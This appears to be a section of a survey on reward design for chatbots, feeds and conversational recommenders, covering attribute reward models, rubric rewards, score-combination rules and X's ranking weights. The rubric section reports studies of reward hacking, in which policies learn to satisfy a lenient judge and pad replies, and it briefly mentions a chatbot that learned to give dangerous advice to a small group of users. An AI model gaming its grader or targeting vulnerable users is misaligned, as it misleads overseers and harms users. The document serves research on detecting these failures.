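If training on attributes improves a reward model's features, ordinary reward models presumably lack some information about those attributes. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called MRMBench to find out what is missing. They freeze a reward model and, for each of six dimensions, train a simple classifier to predict a reply's label from the model's features. The dimensions are harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity,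 with labels from HelpSteer and a safety dataset. If the classifier does well on a dimension, the features contain information about it.

The easy version has two labels per dimension, such as correct and incorrect. The hard version adds a middle label, such as partially correct. The table shows the accuracy of GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, which had the highest average on both versions in the main results.

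| Dimension | Two labels | Three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 90.9% | 87.3% |
| Helpfulness | 71.1% | 71.8% |
| Correctness | 72.6% | 51.5% |
| Coherence | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| Complexity | 91.1% | 59.6% |
| Verbosity | 82.2% | 63.0% |

Correctness was the weakest dimension on the hard version for 12 of the 16 models in the main results, and no model ranked near the top on every dimension. The weakness on correctness is worrying because users are likely to miss the mistakes in a reply that is partly wrong.

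Some of the high scores may mean little. Five different models all got exactly 90.9% on the easy complexity task, which could happen if their classifiers gave the most common label every time. A classifier's success also doesn't prove that the reward depends on the dimension, because a model's features may clearly show that a reply is wrong while its final score gives the error almost no weight.

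Huo and colleagues did find a link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the chatbot trained with it. They trained ten reward models, using two language models and between 50,000 and 400,000 preference pairs, and then trained a chatbot with each. On each dimension, the reward model's accuracy had a correlation above 0.8 with how often the chatbot's replies beat the original chatbot's. But the reward models differed mainly in how much data they were trained on, and more data could improve both measures without one causing the other.

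A second experiment tested the features more directly. During training, the researchers discarded any reply whose features were far from the typical examples for all six dimensions, because they expected its reward to be less reliable. The resulting chatbot won 62.5% of comparisons, against 57.3% with ordinary training and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of replies at random. The features therefore seem to help identify unreliable rewards.

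### Writing the criteria for each prompt

All these models use the same attributes for every prompt, but a correct answer to a medical question depends on facts specific to that question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, therefore have a language model write a new rubric for each one. It starts from a reference answer and lists 7 to 20 criteria, each marked essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. Another language model, the judge, then scores the policy's replies in one of two ways:

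- **Explicit scoring.** The judge decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all of them. Essential criteria count 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoided pitfalls 0.9.
- **Implicit scoring.** The judge sees the whole rubric but gives one overall rating from 1 to 10.

One published rubric is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. In the reference answer, a full correction would take 780 units, but the recommended dose is about 150 because correcting too fast is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, so the weights add up to 5.3.

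Suppose a reply does the calculation correctly but then recommends all 780 units at once, about five times the reference dose. It meets the criteria for using the right formula, using the patient's data and interpreting the test result, which are worth 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, so it scores 2.0 / 5.3, or 0.38. Another important criterion asks for the calculation steps followed by the adjusted dose. A lenient judge might accept the steps alone, which would raise the score to 0.51.

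Implicit scoring did better overall, perhaps because a judge can treat a dangerous dose as outweighing everything else. In the main experiments it improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by 7% on a multiple-choice science test. Both figures are relative to training on a judge's overall rating without a rubric. A smaller experiment, which scored each chatbot on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, compared different sources of criteria:

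| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Much of the benefit seems to come from the reference answer. A rubric without a reference answer did about as well as a plain rating with one. Given a good reference, a model could write criteria about as useful as those of human experts. Rubrics written for each prompt did better than one list of general criteria used for every prompt.

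Later systems use other sources for the criteria. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes rubric writers trained on preference labels, correctness checks or human annotations. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rubrics that grade each quality on a scale from those made up of yes-or-no questions. Yes-or-no rubrics are easier to check, but they can't record how well a reply meets a criterion.

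Several methods from 2026 also change the criteria during training. This training typically compares several replies to the same prompt and favours those with above-average rewards. Once every reply meets a criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to each reward and no longer affects which replies the training favours. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the rubric as this happens, and reports gains supported by both human and model preferences. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria in response to the policy's errors while trying to preserve the original rubric's purpose.

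Standard rubric training adds up the scores for separate criteria before it updates the policy. *RISE-RL* (2026) instead uses individual criteria to guide new attempts, and learns only from guided attempts that improve the full rubric score. It outperformed standard rubric training by an average of 1.3 points for a model with 4 billion parameters and 3.3 points for one with 14 billion. These modest gains suggest that separate scores can help during training even if the final reward is one number.

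### What happens when a policy trains on a rubric

HealthBench scores replies against rubrics. In the main experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini judged replies both in training and in the final test, so a policy could score well by learning to satisfy that judge without giving better answers. This objection applies less to the science test, because its questions have fixed correct answers.

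In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined the problem using different medical and science rubrics. They trained chatbots with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger model as the judge, and had a panel of three leading models from different companies check the results.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward rose sharply while the panel's scores soon levelled off. The researchers looked at criteria that the judge had begun to credit since the previous check. In medicine, the share of these credits that all three panel models rejected grew from 39% to 65% over training, but it stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger judge. Common errors were crediting a two-part criterion when the reply met only half of it, as in the bicarbonate example, and crediting a claim that the reply only implied.

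A second problem lies in the rubrics, and a stronger judge didn't solve it. A panel of models compared the medical chatbot trained with the stronger judge to the original chatbot. The panel preferred the trained chatbot's replies on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. The table shows how the rubric-free ratings changed on a 7-point scale.

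| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a plausible cause. In a sample of their rubrics, about 90% of the weight went to things a reply should contain and only about 9% to checking for errors or unwanted content. A chatbot can meet the first kind of criterion by adding facts and warnings. The trained chatbots did write longer replies with more claims, including more incorrect ones. This evidence is correlational, and the researchers note that they didn't test rubrics with more criteria about what to avoid.

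Adding such criteria may be difficult. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfalls from their rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that models write poor pitfalls because a policy's mistakes are hard to anticipate. HealthBench may also be poorly suited to showing a benefit, since about three-quarters of its weight goes to what a reply should contain.

Developers can detect some of the damage early. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and a stronger judge rejects. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. They collect replies the policy writes with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. With the weak judge, this gap stopped shrinking around when the panel's scores peaked, even though the training reward kept rising. Neither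 check would catch a fault in the rubric itself.

Gold scores kept rising in Zhang and colleagues' study, but rubric-free ratings fell in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, so gains persist under optimisation in some settings but not others. The two studies differ in too many ways to explain why their results diverged, and both use models to judge the outcome.

### Do the scores measure different things?

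ArmoRM's 19 outputs probably represent far fewer than 19 dimensions. About six measure something close to helpfulness or overall quality, and five apply only to code. Wang and colleagues kept near-duplicates, such as HelpSteer's correctness and UltraFeedback's truthfulness, because different raters had followed different instructions. Keeping them is reasonable for prediction, but it makes the number of outputs a poor measure of how much of user satisfaction the model covers. All 19 are also weighted sums of features from a model trained to predict one overall preference, so they may share that model's mistakes.

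Some of the overlap could come from a halo effect in the original ratings, and some from good qualities really occurring together. Zhang and colleagues' theorem depends on overlap from at least one of these sources, because it assumes that attribute ratings rise with the preference score.

Other results suggest that at least some qualities are separate. In the two-label version of MRMBench, a small reward model called RM-Gemma-2B had 71.7% accuracy on helpfulness but only 54.5% on harmlessness. The rubric experiments are stronger evidence, because training raised completeness while it lowered correctness and conciseness. A developer who dropped correctness from the reward because it correlated with completeness in ordinary replies would miss this failure.

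### Expert criteria and the user's own satisfaction

Most of these scores come from people or models other than the user who asked the question. HelpSteer used paid annotators, UltraFeedback used GPT-4, and models write most rubrics from a reference answer. Outside judges often misjudge how satisfied users are, so a reward model that predicts all of these ratings perfectly could make the same mistakes.

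ArmoRM's attributes also cover only some of the four qualities in the film assistant example. It scores honesty directly, and its instruction-following score is fairly close to relevance, but it has no score for the user's effort or for whether the film was new to them. A rubric could include both, but its author would need to know which films the user had seen and how many questions they were willing to answer.

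However, expert criteria can measure qualities that users can't judge. For example, a patient may be delighted with a clear, friendly answer without realizing that it recommends a dangerous dose. If attribute scores agreed perfectly with users' ratings, they would provide no more information than a survey of those users.

It therefore makes sense to test the two kinds of attribute differently. For effort, tone or length, researchers could ask the people who wrote the prompts to rate the replies and check whether the attribute scores predict those ratings better than a single preference score. For correctness and safety, they should compare the scores with the facts, because a user's approval is weak evidence that, for example, a dose is safe.

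## How should several scores be combined, and whose weights should count?

Every system that uses a reward vector needs a rule for combining the scores, and that rule favours some users' priorities over others'. The film assistant can send only one of its two candidate replies, which score (5, 2, 2, 5) and (3, 5, 4, 2). A feed has to put its posts in order, and reinforcement learning usually needs one number per reply.

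### The weights in X's feed

Feeds usually combine predictions with a weighted sum. In 2023 Twitter, now called X, became the first major platform to publish its weights, according to Arvind Narayanan in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*. Twitter kept the weights in a separate file from the code because engineers adjust them so often. Landian News's *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply, and *X just open sourced its algorithm* gives a weight of about −369 for reporting a tweet.

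X released new ranking code in January and May 2026 and added the current weights in August. *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026) lists them in full. The table applies both sets of weights to two invented posts, a holiday photo and a political argument.

| Action | Chance for the photo | Chance for the argument | 2023 weight | August 2026 weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
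| Like | 10% | 3% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 2% | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 0.5% | 3% | 13.5 | 5 |
| Report | 0.01% | 0.05% | −369 | −234 |

With the 2023 weights, the argument wins by 0.25 to 0.10, mostly because of the replies it is predicted to get. With the 2026 weights, the photo wins by 0.072 to 0.058. The predictions about the viewer are the same in both cases.

X also adds 15 to the reply weight when the author and viewer follow each other, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code. That would raise the photo's score to about 0.15 if a friend had posted it. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that predicted replies had been the largest source of "ragebait" and that the boost for friends' posts cut ragebait by an order of magnitude (quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). X hasn't published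 the data behind this claim.

The weights have kept changing. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by early December a like was worth 0.708 and the penalty for a predicted "not interested" had grown from 43.2 to 55.72. Only the ratios between weights affect the ranking, so the penalty became harsher relative to copying a link, whose weight stayed at 20, but milder relative to a like, falling from about 86 likes to 79.

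Mick also describes new labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X's description of the reply label, predicted replies no longer count towards such a post's ranking. One of the switches that would activate this isn't in the public code, so it may not be live yet. Outsiders also can't confirm that X uses the published weights.

### Choosing weights by value and noise

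Platform employees typically choose weights using A/B tests, surveys and their own judgement, because testing every combination would take too many resources. Weights chosen this way can cause serious problems. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each one five times the weight of a like. Its staff later found that the high weight on "angry" had led to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content.

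Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, derive weights from a model in which two producers compete for one user's attention. The user values one producer's item more than the other's. Each behaviour, such as a click or a like, has three properties:

- **Value-faithfulness** is how much more likely the behaviour is on the item that the user values more.
- **Variance** is the random error in the platform's prediction of the behaviour.
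- **Strategy-robustness** is how costly it is for producers to manipulate the behaviour.

The user does best when the weight on each behaviour is proportional to

value-faithfulness / variance.

Suppose shares have a value-faithfulness of 1 and likes only 0.5, but shares are rare, so their predictions have a variance of 4, compared with 1 for likes. The formula gives weights of 0.25 for shares and 0.5 for likes, so likes should get twice the weight even though they are less faithful to value. The better item then ranks first 69% of the time. If the platform ignored variance and gave shares twice the weight of likes, the better item would rank first 67% of the time.

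Strategy-robustness doesn't appear in the formula because both producers in the model put the same effort into manipulating each behaviour, so the ranking stays the same. Producers would still prefer weights on behaviours that are hard to manipulate, because they would then waste less effort on manipulation. But the model assumes that manipulation doesn't change an item's value. Leaked Facebook documents describe European political parties that felt the platform's algorithm had pushed them towards negative messages and more extreme policies. If producers change what they publish in response to the weights, strategy-robustness matters to users too.

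Milli and colleagues tested their formula on about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They treated the "love" reaction as the standard of value and measured every other reaction's value-faithfulness by its correlation with "love". Throughout 2017, they used each month's data to set the weights for ranking the next month's popular links. The formula's weights favoured "love" and "wow", while weights based on value-faithfulness alone favoured "love" and "like".

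The links the formula ranked highest had more user value than those chosen with Facebook's weights or with value-faithfulness alone. They also contained less misinformation and came from higher-quality sites. The gain in value is less convincing because the researchers calculated value from the same six reactions they used for ranking. Fact-checkers and outside experts supplied the ratings of misinformation and site quality, so those results are better evidence that the weights helped.

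### What a weighted sum can't select

Even with ideal weights, a weighted sum will never choose some options. Suppose three replies have these scores for relevance and honesty:

- Reply A: (1, 0)
- Reply B: (0, 1)
- Reply C: (0.4, 0.4)

Suppose reply A scores 1 for relevance and 0 for honesty, reply B scores 0 for relevance and 1 for honesty, and reply C scores 0.4 for both. If relevance has weight w and honesty has weight 1 − w, the totals for A, B and C are w, 1 − w and 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so C never has the highest total, although it may be the only reply that a user would accept.

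Sending A half the time and B the other half gives average scores of (0.5, 0.5), which is better than C on both dimensions, so passing over C is no loss if only averages matter. But each user then gets either a relevant reply that is dishonest or an honest one that is irrelevant. Averages are a reasonable guide for something like novelty, where a familiar film today can balance an obscure one tomorrow, but a poor guide to honesty, because a true answer to one question doesn't repair a false answer to another.

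In chatbot training, the KL term reduces the problem a little. Suppose the three replies start out equally likely and the two weights are equal. With β = 5, training multiplies each reply's probability by exp(5 × total) and rescales, so the policy sends C 23% of the time. That is still less than the original 33%, and no other weights would give C a larger share.

### Other rules for combining scores

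The table shows what other rules would do with the same three replies, where a is relevance and b is honesty.

| Rule | What it maximises | What it selects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w × a + (1 − w) × b | A or B, depending on w |
| Product | a × b | C |
| Threshold for each reply | a, among replies with b of at least 0.3 | C |
| Limit on the average | Average a, with average b of at least 0.3 | A 70% of the time, B 30% |
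| Worst dimension | The smaller of a and b | C |

**A product** gives a total of zero to any reply that scores zero on one dimension. If no score is zero, a high score can still make up for a low one. For example, a reply with scores of 0.9 and 0.2 has a product of 0.18, which beats C's 0.16. Google multiplies engagement by predicted satisfaction, so its method has the same weakness, which its threshold reduces but doesn't remove. Small errors near zero also have large effects, since predicting 0.04 instead of 0.02 doubles the total. The scores must not be negative, because two negative scores would multiply to a positive total.

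**A threshold** on a dimension such as honesty guarantees that every reply the system selects has a high enough predicted score. RecRM, a reward model for conversational recommenders, applies several thresholds in sequence. A selected reply's true score may still be too low, because some replies pass only when the model overestimates their honesty. This risk is greater when the system picks from many candidates. A policy also gains nothing from honesty above the threshold, so training may push it towards replies that barely pass. Developers need a fallback for when no reply passes, such as asking the user a question or declining to recommend anything.

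**A limit on the average** is weaker. Safe RLHF, a method that researchers at Peking University introduced in 2023, trains one model to score helpfulness and a separate cost model to score harm. The policy then maximises average helpfulness while keeping average cost below a limit d. In simplified form, training maximises

average helpfulness − λ × (average cost − d).

While the average cost is above the limit, training raises λ, which increases the penalty for harm. While the cost is below the limit, training lowers λ, but never below zero. Safe RLHF therefore still uses a weighted sum, but developers choose the limit and training adjusts the weight to meet it.

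The table's example works the same way, with a minimum for honesty in place of a maximum for cost. When honesty has the same weight as relevance, A and B each total 1 and C totals 0.8. The policy then never sends C, and the minimum determines how often it sends A and B. A policy can meet a limit on average harm while giving dangerous advice to a small group of users, such as the 2% whom a chatbot learned to recognise in the simulated therapy conversations.

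**Maximising the worst dimension** prevents the policy from sacrificing one quality for the others, but it ignores improvements to anything except the lowest score. A reply with scores of 0.41 and 0.41 would rank above one with 0.40 and 1.00, even though the difference of 0.01 could easily be a prediction error. If the reward model tends to give one dimension lower scores than the rest, that dimension will almost always be the lowest and so determine the ranking.

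### Models that users can steer

All of these rules fix the trade-off before or during training. Two methods leave some of the choice until someone uses the model.

Rewarded Soups, from 2023, trains a separate copy of a model for each reward, starting from the same original. Developers then average the copies' parameters. With two copies, the combined model has parameters

λ × (parameters of copy 1) + (1 − λ) × (parameters of copy 2).

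They can change λ without more training. Directional preference alignment, from 2024, trains one model and puts the weights in its prompt, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.6 for brevity. The squares of the weights add up to 1. Training favours replies whose scores have a high weighted sum under those weights, so the model learns to write differently for different weights.

Neither method guarantees that users will get the trade-off they asked for. Averaging the parameters of a cautious model and a bold one may not produce moderately bold replies, and a model may handle weights poorly if they were rare in its training. Directional preference alignment also still has the limits of a weighted sum. A user who can set every weight could set the weight on honesty to zero and get a sycophantic chatbot, so a provider would probably want a minimum for some scores.

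### Scales as hidden weights

Equal weights don't make two scores equally important. A score's influence on the ranking depends roughly on

weight × how much the score varies between the candidates.

Raw weights can be misleading, as X's show. A report has 468 times the weight of a like, and some users concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that the weights apply to predicted probabilities, and that the code sets them partly by how common each action is. Suppose the predicted chance of a like typically varies by 5 percentage points between posts, and the chance of a report by 0.01 percentage points. Likes would then move the total by 0.025 and reports by 0.023, so their influence would be about equal.

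The usual solution is to standardise each score, as PARADISE does. The weights are then easier to compare, but the result depends on which replies the developer uses to calculate the average and standard deviation. If three candidates have honesty scores of 1, 3 and 5, standardising them as a group gives −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Scores of 4.90, 4.92 and 4.94 give the same numbers, so a trivial difference between honest replies would count as much as the difference between an honest reply and a dishonest one. To avoid this, developers can standardise against a large, fixed collection of replies. They also need to apply any minimum for honesty to the original scores, because the best reply in a bad group would otherwise pass.

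Duplicate scores have a similar effect. For example, a plain average of ArmoRM's 19 outputs would count overall quality about six times. ArmoRM uses prompt-dependent weights instead of a plain average.

The scale used for the scores can also change the ranking, and developers who argue about weights may be overlooking this more important choice. Ranking by a product of scores is the same as ranking by an equally weighted sum of their logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. C loses under an ordinary sum but wins under a sum of logarithms, because logarithms make very low scores count for much more.

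### How long to keep the scores separate

A system can keep its scores separate for most of the process and combine them at the last step. Yan and Li (2026), in *ReAlign*, do part of this for the final ordering of a recommendation list. Their reward model has a separate output for each kind of engagement, and it scores a whole list by adding up, over all positions,

P(user reaches the position) × (w₁ × value 1 + w₂ × value 2 + …).

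If 20% of the remaining users leave after each item, an item in third place gets 64% of the credit it would get in first. People set the weights w by hand to reflect business priorities. Training uses a separate set of weights, which the model learns, to reduce the influence of noisy kinds of feedback. A rare signal could therefore have little effect on what the model learns, even if its business weight is high.

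On Kuaishou data covering watch time, likes, follows and comments, the full system had an NDCG of 0.8551, compared with 0.8487 when a single output replaced the separate ones. This suggests that separate outputs help even when the final result is one number, but the single-output version also lacked automatic balancing of training losses, which may explain some of the difference. The test was offline and all four signals measure engagement, so it provides little evidence about dimensions such as trust or effort.

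ReAlign also combines the scores during training. The reward model turns them into one number, which is used to train a second model, the generator, to order the items. Only the generator runs when users open the app, so the company would have to retrain it to give follows more weight or to let each user choose the weights. An ordinary feed ranker that predicts each action separately can change the weights on its predictions immediately.

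### Learning each user's weights

Using one set of weights for everybody can give users worse replies. Suppose half of users care only about relevance and the other half only about honesty. Reply A is worth 1 to one group and 0 to the other, reply B is the reverse, and reply C is worth 0.4 to everyone. A system that uses each user's own weights can give everyone a reply worth 1. If it has to send everyone the same reply, it must either send half of them a reply worth nothing or send everyone a reply worth 0.4.

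A system can learn a user's weights from what they ask for. Someone who types "cheap and clean hotel" has named two priorities, probably with the more important one first. Cao, Shi and Shroff (2026), in *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries*, study how much a system can learn from such requests. A bandit is an algorithm that repeatedly chooses an option and sees only the result of that choice. In this paper's setting, each option has an average score on every dimension, and its value to the user is the sum of those scores, each multiplied by the user's weight for that dimension.

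The paper models the order of the priorities with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. A user with weights c for price and cleanliness mentions price first with probability

exp(c_price) / (exp(c_price) + exp(c_clean)).

This probability depends only on the difference between the weights. Adding the same amount to both leaves it unchanged, but can change which hotel is best:

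| | User 1: price 2, cleanliness 1 | User 2: price 4, cleanliness 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of mentioning price first | 73% | 73% |
| Hotel A: price 0.9, cleanliness 0.1 | **1.9** | 3.9 |
| Hotel B: price 0.5, cleanliness 0.7 | 1.7 | **4.1** |

One hotel customer cares twice as much about price as about cleanliness, while another cares only a third more about price than cleanliness. Their requests look the same, so a system that learns only from requests has no basis for recommending them different hotels, even though it should. Cao and colleagues prove that any algorithm that estimates preferences only from such requests will keep losing value at a steady rate for some users, however long it runs.

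Their solution also uses feedback on how satisfied the user was with each choice. It looks for weights that predict this feedback well and stay close to the ones implied by the user's requests. Adding the same amount to every weight has little effect on the measure of closeness, so the feedback determines that amount. Using the requests makes the total loss grow more slowly than with earlier methods that used feedback alone, by a factor of √(log T) after T rounds. The system still works if it occasionally misreads a request.

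The theory assumes the system receives both the user's overall satisfaction and the chosen option's score on every dimension. In practice, overall ratings are rare and a reward model has to predict most of the dimension scores, so learning would probably be slower. The theory also assumes a user's average weights stay the same, but a person may want a cheap hotel for a work trip and a quiet one for a holiday.

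### Minority users and harsh raters

Most users provide too little feedback for a system to learn their weights individually, so a developer might group similar users. Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025) do this in *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* to predict satisfaction in 1,300 emotional support conversations. The people seeking help had rated the supporter's messages from 1 to 5 during each conversation.

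By "minority", the paper means people who were less often satisfied, not a demographic group. Users who gave a 4 or 5 more than 60% of the time belong to the majority, and the others, who account for 18.6% of conversations, belong to the minority. The method works in three stages:

1. A language model learns to predict each rating after reasoning about what the user wanted and whether the supporter's approach suited it.
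2. Two copies of this model compete for users. Each user goes to the copy that finds their conversations less surprising, and each copy then trains on its own users. This repeats for ten rounds, without telling the copies who belongs to the minority.
3. Reinforcement learning trains one final model, with a reward of +1 for predicting the right rating and −1 otherwise. The KL term keeps its predictions for each user close to those of that user's group model, instead of one model for everybody.

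Fu and colleagues report that this approach consistently improved predictions of satisfaction, particularly for underrepresented users, but they didn't use it to train a supporter to give better replies.

It is less clear that the two groups want different things. In the majority, 94% of messages that focused on emotions got a high rating, compared with 91% of those that focused on information or advice. In the minority, the figures were 44% and 33%. The researchers take the larger gap in the minority, 11 points compared with 3, as evidence of different preferences, but ratings in the majority had little room to rise. The odds of a high rating were about 1.5 times as high for messages that focused on emotions in the majority, and about 1.6 times as high in the minority. The minority may just rate everything more harshly, in which case its members need a correction to their scores rather than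 separate weights.

The distinction becomes important if a developer wants to protect minorities during training. MaxMin-RLHF, which Fu and colleagues mention as an earlier approach, applies the worst-dimension rule to groups of people. It maximises

the lowest average reward that any group receives.

Training the policy to raise the lowest group average prevents a large group from outvoting a small one, which standard training on pooled preferences can allow. But if one group gives low scores to everything, its average will always be the lowest, and training will focus almost entirely on pleasing that group. Standardising each group's scores would fix this, but it would also hide the problem if the chatbot does serve that group worse. To tell harsh raters from badly served users, a developer needs evidence besides ratings, such as whether people in each group completed their tasks.

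### Who should set the weights

The strongest reason to let users set their own weights is that they know things about their priorities that their behaviour doesn't show. Epstein and colleagues, for example, found that X's feed promoted posts that conflicted with people's stated values. The same team has built a browser extension that re-ranks feeds by users' stated values, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). Epstein warns that such feeds could do little more than echo users' tastes, though a user could also ask for variety.

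However, most people will probably never adjust sliders, and those who do may not predict the effects correctly. Moving the "novelty" weight from 0.2 to 0.4 could change nothing or fill the feed with posts from strangers, depending on the scale of the score. Requests in ordinary language would be easier, but the system would still have to turn "a bit more adventurous" into a number.

Inferred weights are a sensible default because they require no effort from users and can adapt as people change. Their main weakness is that they can repeat the errors of engagement signals. For example, someone who replies angrily to political posts may appear to value political debate. Cao and colleagues' result suggests using stated priorities to guide the estimate and satisfaction ratings to correct it.

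Providers have to set some weights themselves because replies and posts affect other people. A user's preference for false stories about a neighbour shouldn't determine how widely those stories spread. But providers also have their own interests. ReAlign's weights explicitly represent business importance, and a company could present a weight on time spent as a measure of quality. Publishing the weights, as X has done, at least makes self-interested choices easier to challenge, although it also shows producers which behaviours to pursue.

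It seems best to let providers decide some dimensions and users decide others. Providers should set minimums for safety and factual accuracy and apply them to each reply or post where possible, since an average can hide serious failures. Within those limits, users should have the final say over matters such as length, novelty and how many questions they are willing to answer. The system can infer a starting point, but it should show users its inferences in terms they can understand and let them correct them. For example, a film viewer who once answered ten questions may have been unusually patient that evening, so the system shouldn't assume they will accept ten every time.

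## How are rewards built for systems that recommend through conversation?

A conversational recommender asks questions, suggests items and explains its suggestions over several turns. Asking more questions usually improves the match, but answering them takes effort. The system can also recommend a suitable film but misstate its reviews or explain the choice at too much length. Developers building a reward for such a system have to decide how to weigh a better match against extra turns, and how much to reward a good recommendation when its explanation is bad.

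### Success and satisfaction in one reward

PARADISE treated success and effort as predictors of satisfaction. Ultes and Maier (2021), in *Blending Task Success and User Satisfaction*, instead trained a system on success and estimated satisfaction together. The system helps people find a restaurant in Cambridge by asking about food, area and price. At the end of each dialogue it receives

reward = w × (20 if the task succeeded, otherwise 0) + (1 − w) × 5 × (quality − 1) − number of turns.

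Quality is scored from 1 to 5 and rescaled so that its term also runs from 0 to 20. The score comes from a model trained on experts' turn-by-turn ratings of 200 recorded calls to a bus information line. Experts rather than callers rated the calls because callers' ratings vary so much.

With this sum, a failed dialogue can earn more than a successful one if its quality is higher. For example, if w is 0.2 and both dialogues take eight turns, a failed dialogue with a quality of 4 earns 0.8 × 15 − 8 = 4, while a successful one with a quality of 2 earns 4 + 4 − 8 = 0. Ultes and Maier therefore also tried a gated version, which removes the quality term whenever the task fails. The failed dialogue then earns −8, and the successful one still earns 0.

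| Weight on success (w) | Success rate, plain sum | Success rate, gated | Quality, plain sum | Quality, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 80% | 2.58 | 2.75 |
| 0.3 | 83% | 85% | 2.50 | 2.79 |
| 0.6 | 88% | 88% | 2.34 | 2.54 |
| 1 | 90% | 87% | 1.96 | 2.31 |

Ultes and Maier recommend a weight of 0.6. With the gate, this weight gives higher quality than rewarding success alone and about the same success rate. They suggest that the gate improves quality by removing noise from failed dialogues. But the two formulas are identical at a weight of 1, yet the quality gap there (0.35) is one of the largest they found. Each policy learned all the weights together, so the gate's effect at other weights may have carried over. With only five training runs per formula, chance is also a plausible explanation.

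The relative weight of quality and success affected which questions the system asked more than how many it asked. Dialogues averaged between 7.4 and 7.9 turns at every setting. With more weight on quality, the system more often confirmed what it had heard ("You'd like Italian food?"), while with more weight on success, it asked for something new in many of the same situations.

All the users were simulated, and the model that supplied the quality reward also scored the results. That model is fairly crude. On average, it correctly identified 44% of the cases at each quality level, compared with 20% for guessing and 69% for human experts, but it was usually within one level. Ultes and Maier left a test with people for future work.

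### Learning what each question is worth

A reward given at the end of a conversation doesn't show which questions helped, so developers often set rewards for individual steps by hand. One common scheme gives +1 for an accepted recommendation, −0.1 for a rejected one, +0.1 when the user says yes to a question about their tastes, −0.1 when they say no, and −0.3 if they quit.

Chu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Multi-Objective Intrinsic Reward Learning for Conversational Recommender Systems*, object that a yes isn't always useful and a no isn't always wasted. Someone who likes pop could want any of thousands of songs, while someone who rejects heavy metal has ruled out a lot of rock. Their method, CRSIRL, learns an extra reward for each action by solving two nested optimisation problems:

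1. **Inner problem.** The policy takes a training step to increase the success reward plus λ times the learned reward.
2. **Outer problem.** The method adjusts the learned reward so that the policy, after taking that step, does better on two objectives.

One objective gives an action credit for moving the right item up the ranking, which favours short conversations. The system can calculate this credit only after the user has accepted an item. The other objective applies the Bradley–Terry formula to whole conversations, ranking successful conversations above failed ones and short successes above long ones.

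The two objectives can pull the policy in different directions. If g₁ and g₂ are their gradients, the directions in which each changes fastest, the method chooses the α between 0 and 1 that minimises

‖α × g₁ + (1 − α) × g₂‖².

Suppose g₁ is (4, 0) and g₂ is (0, 2). Equal weights give a step in the direction (2, 1), which improves the first objective four times as fast as the second. The formula gives α = 0.2 and the direction (0.8, 1.6), which improves both at the same rate.

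In one music conversation, the target was the band Franz Ferdinand. The simulated user said yes when asked about pop, but the question received a reward of −0.082 because it narrowed the choice very little. A question about good vocalists received 0.043, even though the user answered no. Questions about indie and punk, which describe the band well, received 0.167 and 0.224.

The researchers tested CRSIRL on two versions of a music dataset and one dataset of local businesses, with a limit of 15 turns. The table shows the success rate and the average number of turns. "Success reward only" is their own policy before they trained it with the learned reward.

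| Dataset | Best earlier method | Success reward only | CRSIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music, 33 broad attributes | 63.0%, 10.16 turns | 72.4%, 10.42 turns | 77.2%, 10.12 turns |
| Music, 8,438 attributes | 78.8%, 7.58 turns | 88.2%, 7.41 turns | 91.3%, 6.79 turns |
| Local businesses | 52.0%, 11.31 turns | 59.8%, 10.95 turns | 62.2%, 10.61 turns |

Between two-thirds and three-quarters of the gain in success came without the learned reward. CRSIRL trained for longer than the policy in the middle column, which could explain some of the rest. The learned reward probably helps, but a plain reward for success was already better than most of the hand-written schemes.

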